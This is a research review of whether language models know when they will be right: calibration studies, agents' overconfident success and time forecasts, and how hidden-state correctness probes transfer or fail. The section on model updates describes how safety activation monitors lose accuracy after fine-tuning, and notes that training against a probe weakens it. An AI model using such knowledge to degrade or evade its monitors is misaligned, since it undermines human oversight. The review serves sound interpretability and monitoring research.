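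A model that gets most questions right can seem to judge its own knowledge well just by always saying it knows the answer, and *d*′ guards against this. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% of the questions right, and its replies about whether it knew the answer matched the outcome 90.7% of the time. Saying "yes" to every question would have matched 92.7% of the time. Its *d*′ was 0.68, the lowest of the three proprietary models tested, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

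To train the model, the researchers make many copies of it with small random changes to the weights. Each copy earns one point for a correct answer and one for accurately reporting whether it knows the answer. The researchers then shift the original weights towards the changes that earned the most points, and repeat the process. Without the point for correct answers, a model could earn a perfect score by getting everything wrong and saying it knows nothing.

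| Model | *d*′ before | *d*′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The published figures imply that the trained Qwen2.5 3B responded "yes" for about 71% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong, compared with 23% and 15% before training. Unlike meta-*d*′, this measure doesn't adjust for how good a model is at the task, and four of the five models also became more accurate. But the smallest Qwen improved about as much as the others while its accuracy fell slightly, so higher accuracy can't explain the whole effect.

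When Park and colleagues used the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a confidence score, all three trained Qwen models reached an AUROC of about 0.75. The improvement also appeared with a prompt, not used in training, that let the models reply "I don't know". In Qwen2.5 3B, the match between declining to answer and being wrong rose from 60% to 78%.

To rule out that the models were only reacting to familiar subjects, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B fictional facts before training its self-reports on ordinary trivia. On questions about the fictional facts, *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of self-reports that matched the outcome fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. With about 51% of the answers correct, these figures are consistent only if the model's self-report was "no" on nearly every question. The 0.65 may therefore depend on very few "yes" reports, and is much weaker evidence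 of self-knowledge than it looks.

Park and colleagues didn't measure consistency, so the trained models may have learned to report how consistent their answers are, as Yax and colleagues' models did. One could test this by checking their replies to questions they reliably get wrong.

### Choices instead of ratings

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided relying on models' self-reports by borrowing a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers a new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. If the model can use a signal of its own confidence, it should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

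A model could also delegate questions that look hard to everyone. Ackerman controlled for features such as a question's topic and length and, where available, people's ratings of its difficulty. For models that provide token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of science and factual questions, the correlation between choosing to answer and being right never exceeded 0.3 after these adjustments, though it tended to be higher in newer models.

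A model can be confident and wrong, so accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for confidence. Ackerman therefore compared the choices with the spread of each model's answer probabilities as well, measured in a separate test. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. The models' choices followed their uncertainty more closely than their mistakes, which fits the results on consistency.

The models used this information poorly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those questions. OpenAI's models were often reluctant to delegate at all. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

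Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict the particular answer it would give. The model sees a question from an earlier test, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said. Because small changes in wording can change an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a version that described the earlier response as "lost in transmission".

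Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong. Some may have done so by choosing more randomly or picking an implausible option. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed checks against these explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions, and when they switched, they tended to pick their second choice. This is evidence that, without special training, these models can do the kind of self-simulation that could explain the results of *Looking Inward*. However, even the best model changed its answers only about half as often as it should have. Models were also less likely to change the answers they were most certain of, although those should have been the easiest to predict.

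## Predicting success on whole tasks

Answering a trivia question usually means recalling one fact, which a model either knows or doesn't by the time it has read the question. Fixing a bug in a large program can take dozens of steps, most of which depend on the results of earlier ones. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the job without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to about 54%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but a small error in estimating how reliably an agent completes each step can still cause a large error in estimating its chance of finishing the job.

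Most of the evidence on whole tasks is behavioural. Researchers ask an agent how likely it is to succeed and compare its answer with the result, without examining its hidden states. This shows how accurate the stated estimates are, but not whether the hidden states contain better information.

### Confidence before and during coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began by measuring how confident models were before attempting 1,140 short Python tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families gave the probability that they would solve each task, then attempted it separately. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

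Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. More capable models were generally no better at this. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and apparently had a higher AUROC. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

Another experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that agents solve by editing existing code. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per problem. After each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding, and gave a final estimate after submitting their work.

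Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their final estimates than in their estimates after the first tool call. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

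The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then rose slowly on the problems they went on to fail, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. This is probably because good and bad attempts look similar to the agent as it works, since in both it finds a relevant file, changes it and sees some tests pass. Several Sonnet models were much better at telling successes from failures when asked to reflect on their submitted answer, so they had some evidence of failure that they had not used in their running estimates.

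### Longer jobs and newer agents

The newest models in those experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents have since become far more capable, but their forecasts are still too optimistic. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), Cole, Dimakis and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, engineering tasks such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents can develop their work on provided cases but are scored on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best attainable result.

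After each run, the researchers gave the same model the instructions and the log of the run, and asked it to forecast the hidden score. Even with the log, every model's average forecast on the 21 tasks analysed was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0, 40 for Gemini 4 Argon and 21 on average. The models also gave a range that should have contained the score 80% of the time. The score fell within that range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

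Most of the error came from misjudging the hidden cases. The agents' work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, but the models predicted a difference of only 5.5 points. In two of the tasks, solutions had to work on new machines or new regions. Forecasts for those tasks averaged 75 to 82, while the actual scores were 24 to 33. About half of all runs included a warning that the work might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated.

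The researchers' choice of tasks probably exaggerates this optimism, because they rejected any task on which a frontier agent already scored well. Forecasts that were right on average across all engineering tasks would still look too high on a set picked for low scores.

The forecasts were better at ranking attempts. Each model attempted each task eight times, and choosing the attempt with the highest forecast captured 41% of the gain from choosing the best attempt in hindsight. Choosing by the score on the provided cases captured 50%. The models could therefore partly tell their better attempts from their worse ones, even though they overrated nearly all of them. But they made these forecasts by reading a log that another model could also read, so the result is not evidence of privileged knowledge.

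Agents' forecasts of their own running time err in the other direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8-fold |
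| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. These agents overestimated it, so general optimism about their own work can't explain both their time forecasts and their success forecasts. Their time forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, which means they could tell long tasks from short ones. In a preliminary study, Sol and an earlier Fable model gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves, so they weren't simply repeating how long people take. Running time also depends on how fast the provider's computers generate text, which a model has no obvious way to predict.

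The agents could estimate quite accurately how long a finished run had taken, but only when the transcript contained timestamps or other clues about time. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. The accurate estimates evidently came from reading the record of the run, which an outsider could also have done.

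### Confidence halfway through a job

A forecast is most useful while there is still time to act on it. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tracked how well models' stated confidence predicted the outcome of a run at each step from start to end. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters each tried 646 difficult questions eight times, searching the web for answers and stating their confidence at every step.

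The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but only 0.60 halfway through and less than 0.70 nine tenths of the way through. Token probabilities were weaker predictors throughout, and combining them with stated confidence did not improve the predictions. The models were overconfident halfway through. Their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed.

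Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches as it tried several combinations of these clues. It then opened the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 85%. The earlier low ratings were based on searches that had little to do with the final result.

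On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one detected switch, and the average was 8.5. In the five steps before the last switch, confidence had almost no relation to whether the final answer was right, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlations were 0.3 to 0.5. This fits the explanation, but some of the rise may come from the agent being closer to the end of the run.

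For comparison, the researchers tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line coding tasks. Commands change files, which makes it harder to start again in a new direction, and the agents switched paths much less often.

| Point in the run | Web research, AUROC | Command-line tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.60 | 0.66–0.78 |
| End | 0.85 | 0.79–0.87 |

Early confidence seems to predict the outcome better when the work already done limits what the agent can do next.

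An agent can also make a poor forecast because it is wrong about what it has already done. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated indoor scenes. Before, during and after each task, the model listed the requirements it expected to have met by the end and gave the probability that its list was exactly right. During the task, it separately reported which requirements it had met so far. In about half of the runs, the simulator disrupted the work, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

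The models' forecasts of the final result started close to complete success and fell towards the actual result as the work went on. Their judgements of current progress got worse, and late in the task they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easy to judge at first, when the agent has usually completed nothing, and harder once it must check which earlier results still hold.

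In one case, the agent dropped a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model inferred from the empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level had not changed. When a model counted an ineffective step like this as progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average and its forecast accuracy fell by 27.

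In *EmbodiedMonitor*, confidence stated before the task separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87, much better than the halfway figure for web research. But the two figures measure different things, because *EmbodiedMonitor* counts a correct prediction of failure as a correct forecast. Its tasks also ranged from a single gesture to chores with several goals, so a model could recognise many of the hard ones from the instructions.

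The falling forecasts in *EmbodiedMonitor* also contrast with the Sonnet models' growing overconfidence on SWE-Bench. Feedback may explain the difference. An agent in a simulated kitchen can usually see whether the bread is gone, while a coding agent's success depends on tests it never sees.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A high AUROC during a task can mean that the agent recognises a hard task, that it notices an attempt going badly, or merely that its confidence falls with time. Falling confidence can predict failure because failed attempts tend to run longer. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed after 12 steps each and the other 80 fail after reaching a limit of 50. Every step after the twelfth belongs to a failed attempt, so an agent that lowered its confidence at each step would get a high AUROC across all steps, even if it couldn't tell which attempts would succeed.

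Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated these explanations while training Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for an eventual success and 0 for a failure, the reward for the estimate is

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. The average score is highest when the estimate equals the model's true chance of success. The main experiment tested four variants of the reward on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with six attempts at each task during training.

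To remove the effect of time, Hathidara looked at only the first three steps. Comparing average confidence between tasks shows whether the agent recognises hard ones, while comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task shows whether it can tell how an attempt is going.

| Comparison over the first three steps | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| All successful and failed attempts | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
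| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

All four variants clearly improved overall. Training mainly helped the agent recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, although this gain was clearly above zero for only one variant. Training did not make the agent better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, but that comparison used only the 15 to 20 tasks that had both, too few to detect a small effect.

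Calibration improved, as the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The controls matter even more in a second experiment, in which Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.46 to 0.85, but a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.80. After Hathidara removed what those two features could explain, the trained confidence still scored 0.81, so most of its signal did not come from them. On ALFWorld, the same correction reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.63.

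Results on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, gave some evidence that success could be predicted for individual attempts. Training raised the AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same game by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the full run. Every attempt at a game starts from the same description, so the extra information at the first step could only have come from the action the agent had just chosen.

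Recognising hard tasks is useful, but it's weak evidence of self-knowledge, because an observer with a record of this agent's results could learn to do it too.

The same three explanations could apply to probes of agents' hidden states. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains linear probes to classify the hidden state at each step of a run as success or failure. Such a probe could separate the two groups by detecting hard tasks or late steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) partly addresses this problem by applying linear probes after an agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns and comparing them with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. It also puts all attempts at a task in either the training data or the test data, so a probe can't score well by memorising which tasks fail.

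In experiments on single problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes predicted how hard people find a problem about as well as nonlinear probes did, but they missed some of the information about success when a model reasoned at length. A linear probe on a working agent might therefore predict the task's difficulty well but miss much of what determines whether the current attempt will succeed.

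### Self-knowledge and knowledge of AI in general

If forecasts mostly reflect difficulty, a model may be predicting how any similar model would do. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models to rank groups of four academic questions by how hard each would be for them. The true ranking put the questions a model answered correctly ahead of those it got wrong, and ordered the correct ones from fewest tokens used to most. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts without reasoning (68.3% against 68.7%). A model could reach these scores just by expecting abstract algebra to be harder than general knowledge.

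In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of nine models from six labs in nine evaluations, running three models both with and without reasoning. The evaluations covered capability and several kinds of misbehaviour, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. The researchers showed each model the exact test items and asked how often it would behave in a given way. To add the missing comparison, they then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the model's actual behaviour.

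| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. Averaging other models' answers about themselves worked better than either. A model's answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (+0.27 against +0.25). The frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear advantage over smaller ones.

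When asked about "you", models did predict less harmful behaviour and higher capability scores than when asked about AI agents in general. This favourable bias may contribute to the overconfidence that other researchers found on coding and engineering tasks.

Blandfort and Pawar caution that in some evaluations there is very little self-knowledge to find. They estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to that model as

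specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average results of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. On capability the share is about 4%, so *r* is about 98% of *c*. Models do poorly on the same subjects, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could barely improve on a prediction based on other models' results. Failing to find self-knowledge there is therefore weak evidence that models lack it.

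The 4% also describes averages over whole subjects. Two models may both score lower on law than on geography and still fail on different law questions. Averaging by subject hides these differences, and earlier tests found small signs of private knowledge in them.

The models differed much more in two evaluations of how agents follow policies while using tools. There, a model's answers about itself did predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general, with correlations of +0.11 and +0.22 compared with −0.09 and +0.02. But other models' answers about themselves predicted it about as well or better, at +0.24 and +0.21, so the advantage isn't evidence that models have private knowledge of themselves. The models also saw only the opening of each interaction, so even one with accurate self-knowledge might have struggled to predict what it would do many steps later.

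## How the signal fails when conditions change

Defenders of the correctness signal see it as a general sense of competence that a model applies across subjects. Critics think a model contains many local regularities, and that a probe finds whichever ones its training questions share. Under both views, a probe should score well on new questions of the same kind. They disagree about whether the same probe should still score well when researchers change the task, the wording or the model.

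A probe may score lower after such a change because the new questions are harder for any probe to predict, or because the old direction no longer fits. To tell these apart, researchers can train a second probe on the new questions and see how much better it does.

### A new kind of task

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, then read each program and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was correct. A linear probe on the hidden state just before that answer predicted whether the program would pass its tests. The baseline was the probability the model gave to "Yes". LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC.

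| Probe trained on | Tested on | Qwen, probe | Qwen, "Yes" | gpt-oss, probe | gpt-oss, "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Puzzles | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.723 |
| Library tasks | Puzzles | 0.697 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Library tasks | Library tasks | 0.688 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.646 |
| Puzzles | Library tasks | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.648 |

Qwen's probe trained on puzzles had an AUROC of 0.844 on puzzles but 0.656 on library tasks. Most of that drop came from the tasks themselves, since a probe trained on library tasks reached only 0.688 on them. The probe trained on library tasks transferred poorly to puzzles, where it scored 0.697, far below both the probe trained on puzzles and the probability of "Yes", which needs no labelled examples.

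The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict was right. This differs from predicting whether the program is correct, because a model that rejects a broken program has given a correct verdict. The verdict probes fell to chance when the kind of task changed. When probes trained on puzzles were tested on library tasks, Qwen's score fell from 0.699 to 0.480 and gpt-oss's from 0.829 to 0.478.

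Performance fell less when only the programming language changed. On problems available in Python, C++ and Java, the score of the probe for working programs fell from 0.878 to 0.790 in Qwen and from 0.859 to 0.693 in gpt-oss. The score from using the probability of "Yes" as the predictor barely changed, at about 0.76 in Qwen and 0.69 in gpt-oss. The trained probe therefore lost its entire advantage over that predictor in gpt-oss, and its remaining advantage in Qwen could be due to chance.

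One predictor of Qwen's verdicts lost less accuracy when the language changed. It used only six directions in the hidden state. The researchers chose them because copying that part of the hidden state from one program to another gave the second program the first one's verdict. The predictor's AUROC fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 when the language changed, while six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61. Information that a model uses may therefore transfer better than information that is only correlated with success. But this predictor had no clear advantage in gpt-oss or in predicting whether programs worked, and it too fell to chance when Qwen's puzzles were replaced with library tasks.

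Much of the signal that carried over reflected which problems were hard, while information about the particular program faded most. In Qwen, a probe applied before the model had written any code predicted success about as well as one applied after it had read the finished program (0.891 and 0.886). In gpt-oss, reading the program helped. The probe ranked a working program above a failing one for the same problem 77% of the time, but only 61% once the programming language changed.

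*DECK* (2026) suggests that unanswerable questions are another weak point. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on answers to trivia questions scored 0.70 to 0.74 on other trivia answers. On SelfAware, a collection built around questions with no known answer, it was near chance at two of the four layers tested and only slightly better at the others.

### Falsehoods that sound true

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found some early evidence for an internal signal of truth by training a small nonlinear classifier on a model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would rarely write such a sentence, so a classifier could do well by detecting how odd the sentence is.

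In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the original results, then made the true and false statements harder to tell apart using perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the tenth of candidates the model rated most likely, and replaced the false version with one whose perplexity was at most about 10% above the true one's. For example, the false statement "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" became "Tantalum has the symbol Tm".

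They also built a test from the models' own answers to trivia questions. They sampled ten answers per question and kept the questions the model got right about half the time. For instance, Llama 2-7b wrote both that Guinevere was married to Arthur and that she was married to Lancelot. The table gives accuracy, with chance at about 50%.

| Test statements | Training statements | Llama 2-7b, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 |
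|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 83% | 71% |
| Plausible | Original | 74% | 65% |
| Plausible | Plausible | 77% | 64% |
| Model's own answers | Model's own answers | 59% | 58% |

Training on plausible statements hardly improved a classifier's results on them, so the original classifier had learned something that carried over. The smaller, harder set contained less for any classifier to detect. The drop to 59% is more serious because those classifiers had been trained on the same kind of answer they were tested on. Classifiers trained on the original statements also did poorly on the models' answers.

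Servedio and colleagues conclude that results from artificial statements don't transfer well to text that models generate. This is partly because they kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, which removed the clearest cases and most of the differences in difficulty that a probe could use. The 59% is therefore a poor estimate of how a probe would do on ordinary questions. It does suggest that probes do poorly on questions that get mixed answers, which many experiments leave out.

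### Finding the step that went wrong

A model with a general sense of its own competence might be expected to detect when its solution goes wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tried to locate that moment in the long written reasoning of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems.

The researchers restarted the model from successive points in each wrong solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. The failing step is the first from which that rate stays at or below 10%. If a sign error ruins a promising solution, for example, the rate is high before the error and close to zero afterwards. Some solutions had no chance from the start, and others could still have succeeded at every point they tested.

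The failing step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through the solution for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B. A rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length is therefore a strong baseline. On Qwen3-4B, this rule came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained to find the failing step from the hidden states of the entire solution reached 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, but no clear gain under the other. On Qwen3-8B, a different kind of probe reached 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

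These negative results are limited because the labels came from only a few restarts, and repeating the procedure with more restarts often identified a different failing step. The researchers also stored some hidden states from slightly too early in the text. The averaged probes' gain suggests that the states contain a little information about the failing step, and better labels might make it easier to find.

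Predicting whether the final answer would be right was easier. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. Controlling for problem difficulty, solution length and three other simple variables lowered this to 0.73 and 0.72. A classifier using only features of the visible text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to those features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe captured some information that they missed.

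But the same probe was more likely to miss some of the worst failures than milder ones. On Qwen3-8B, it gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable. Difficulty, length and the initial chance of success explained only part of this gap. A second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained partly on the restart success rates, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The two probes also differed in other ways, but the reversal shows that a probe's score depends on what its designers trained it to predict.

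### When the model changes

Companies often compress a model or train it further after someone has built a probe for it. Most tests of whether a fixed probe still works after such changes use probes for harmful requests or private data, so they provide only indirect evidence about probes for correctness.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied four kinds of safety probe to updated versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trained a small set of added weights.

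| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases that lost at least 0.05 | Cases that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | about −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The loss varied by subject. Probes for private data lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, while probes that separated unsafe requests from similarly worded safe ones lost that much in 8%. In a smaller check, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the loss, because the information was still in the hidden states but had moved. Duan could often repair the old probe without new labels by fitting a map from the updated model's hidden states back to the original's.

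Larger changes to a model can degrade probes less than these figures suggest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes that detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to the models' chat versions and to versions trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.03.

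Geometry partly explains this. If the direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or 82% at 35°. In the models trained on another model's reasoning, the probes kept more, between 88% and 98%.

The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. Tsatsos picked layers that worked well in the base model, while Duan included six fixed layers. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that privacy probes moved from Qwen 2.5 7B to its chat version got worse at most layers but stayed accurate at several later ones.

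Quantisation is probably a minor problem for detecting correctness itself, too. In *DECK*, the last-layer hidden states of 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and the probe gave similar results on both. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that probes can separate right from wrong answers in 4-bit models, but did not compare the results with those from full-precision models.

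The effect of fine-tuning on correctness signals is less clear. In Gottesman and Geva's experiment, an unchanged probe detected the new knowledge a model gained from training on one subject, but not its falling accuracy on others. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on question answering and trained new probes afterwards. Some of the new probes did better than the original models' probes, and others did worse. Output measures improved more consistently. On trivia, the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B's answer probability rose from 0.82 to between 0.87 and 0.89, although accuracy improved by only a few points. The researchers link the gains mainly to answers becoming more uniform in length, so the gains don't show that the model became more aware of its mistakes.

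Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less informative, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found with a fixed probe for harmful content.

### Why a direction stops working

One explanation is that models use different directions for different skills. Orgad and colleagues favoured this view after their probes transferred poorly between tasks that required different abilities. But poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction, because the probe may have given that direction too little weight.

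Suppose right and wrong answers in the training questions differ by one standard deviation along a general direction and by two along a direction specific to those questions. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, the best probe gives the specific direction twice the weight and reaches an AUROC of 0.94. On a new subject where only the general direction is useful, the specific one adds noise and the AUROC drops to 0.62. A probe using only the general direction would score 0.76 on both the training questions and the new subject.

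*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found evidence that models represent true and false statements with a mixture of general and domain-specific directions. The researchers trained on several domains together and extracted directions that worked across all of them. After removing those, they found others that worked in only one domain. Probes trained on a single domain don't naturally separate the two kinds of direction.

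A probe can also learn a cue that matches the label only in its training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements worked almost perfectly on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They were presumably detecting whether two things belong together, as Paris and France do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers handled negated statements well. Yax and colleagues found a milder version of this problem: trained confidence tracked accuracy on familiar questions but consistency on others.

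Labels are another source of local cues, because a probe partly learns how its grader marks answers. The grader in the study by Subhnil and colleagues marked some yes-or-no answers wrong because the model wrote "true" instead of "yes". Correcting these labels raised the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004, so grading doesn't explain that study's results. Hu and colleagues found that five human annotators agreed with the study's automatic grader on 99% of 100 trivia answers. Grading probably matters more when researchers move a probe between datasets with different grading rules.

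### Signals that carry over

Purely local regularities do not easily explain why Ferrando and colleagues' name features worked across four kinds of subject, or why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes carried over to other factual questions, though not to mathematical word problems. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews related work, including evidence that training on diverse datasets together improves transfer. The mixture explanation predicts this, because a cue that helps on only one dataset gets less weight.

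The most striking transfer is between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each example by its position relative to 300 reference examples. They joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, *u*, and computed its angle to the corresponding vector *v* for each reference example:

angle = arccos(*u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖))

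The result is a list of 300 angles, each of which means the same thing in every model, regardless of the model's size. A probe trained on one model's list can therefore be applied to another's without new labels.

The researchers applied this method 128 tokens into solutions to mathematics problems, using four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. When moved to a new model, the angle-based probe predicted whether the solution would be right with an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 on the model it was trained on. An ordinary probe trained on the new model scored 0.779. When only the dataset changed, from competition problems to GSM8K's school problems, the angle-based probe scored 0.753 and the ordinary one 0.630. When both the model and the dataset changed, the angle-based probe scored 0.705.

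Probes trained on other models failed to detect the signal in GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) similarly found that making two models' hidden states more alike doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer better between them.

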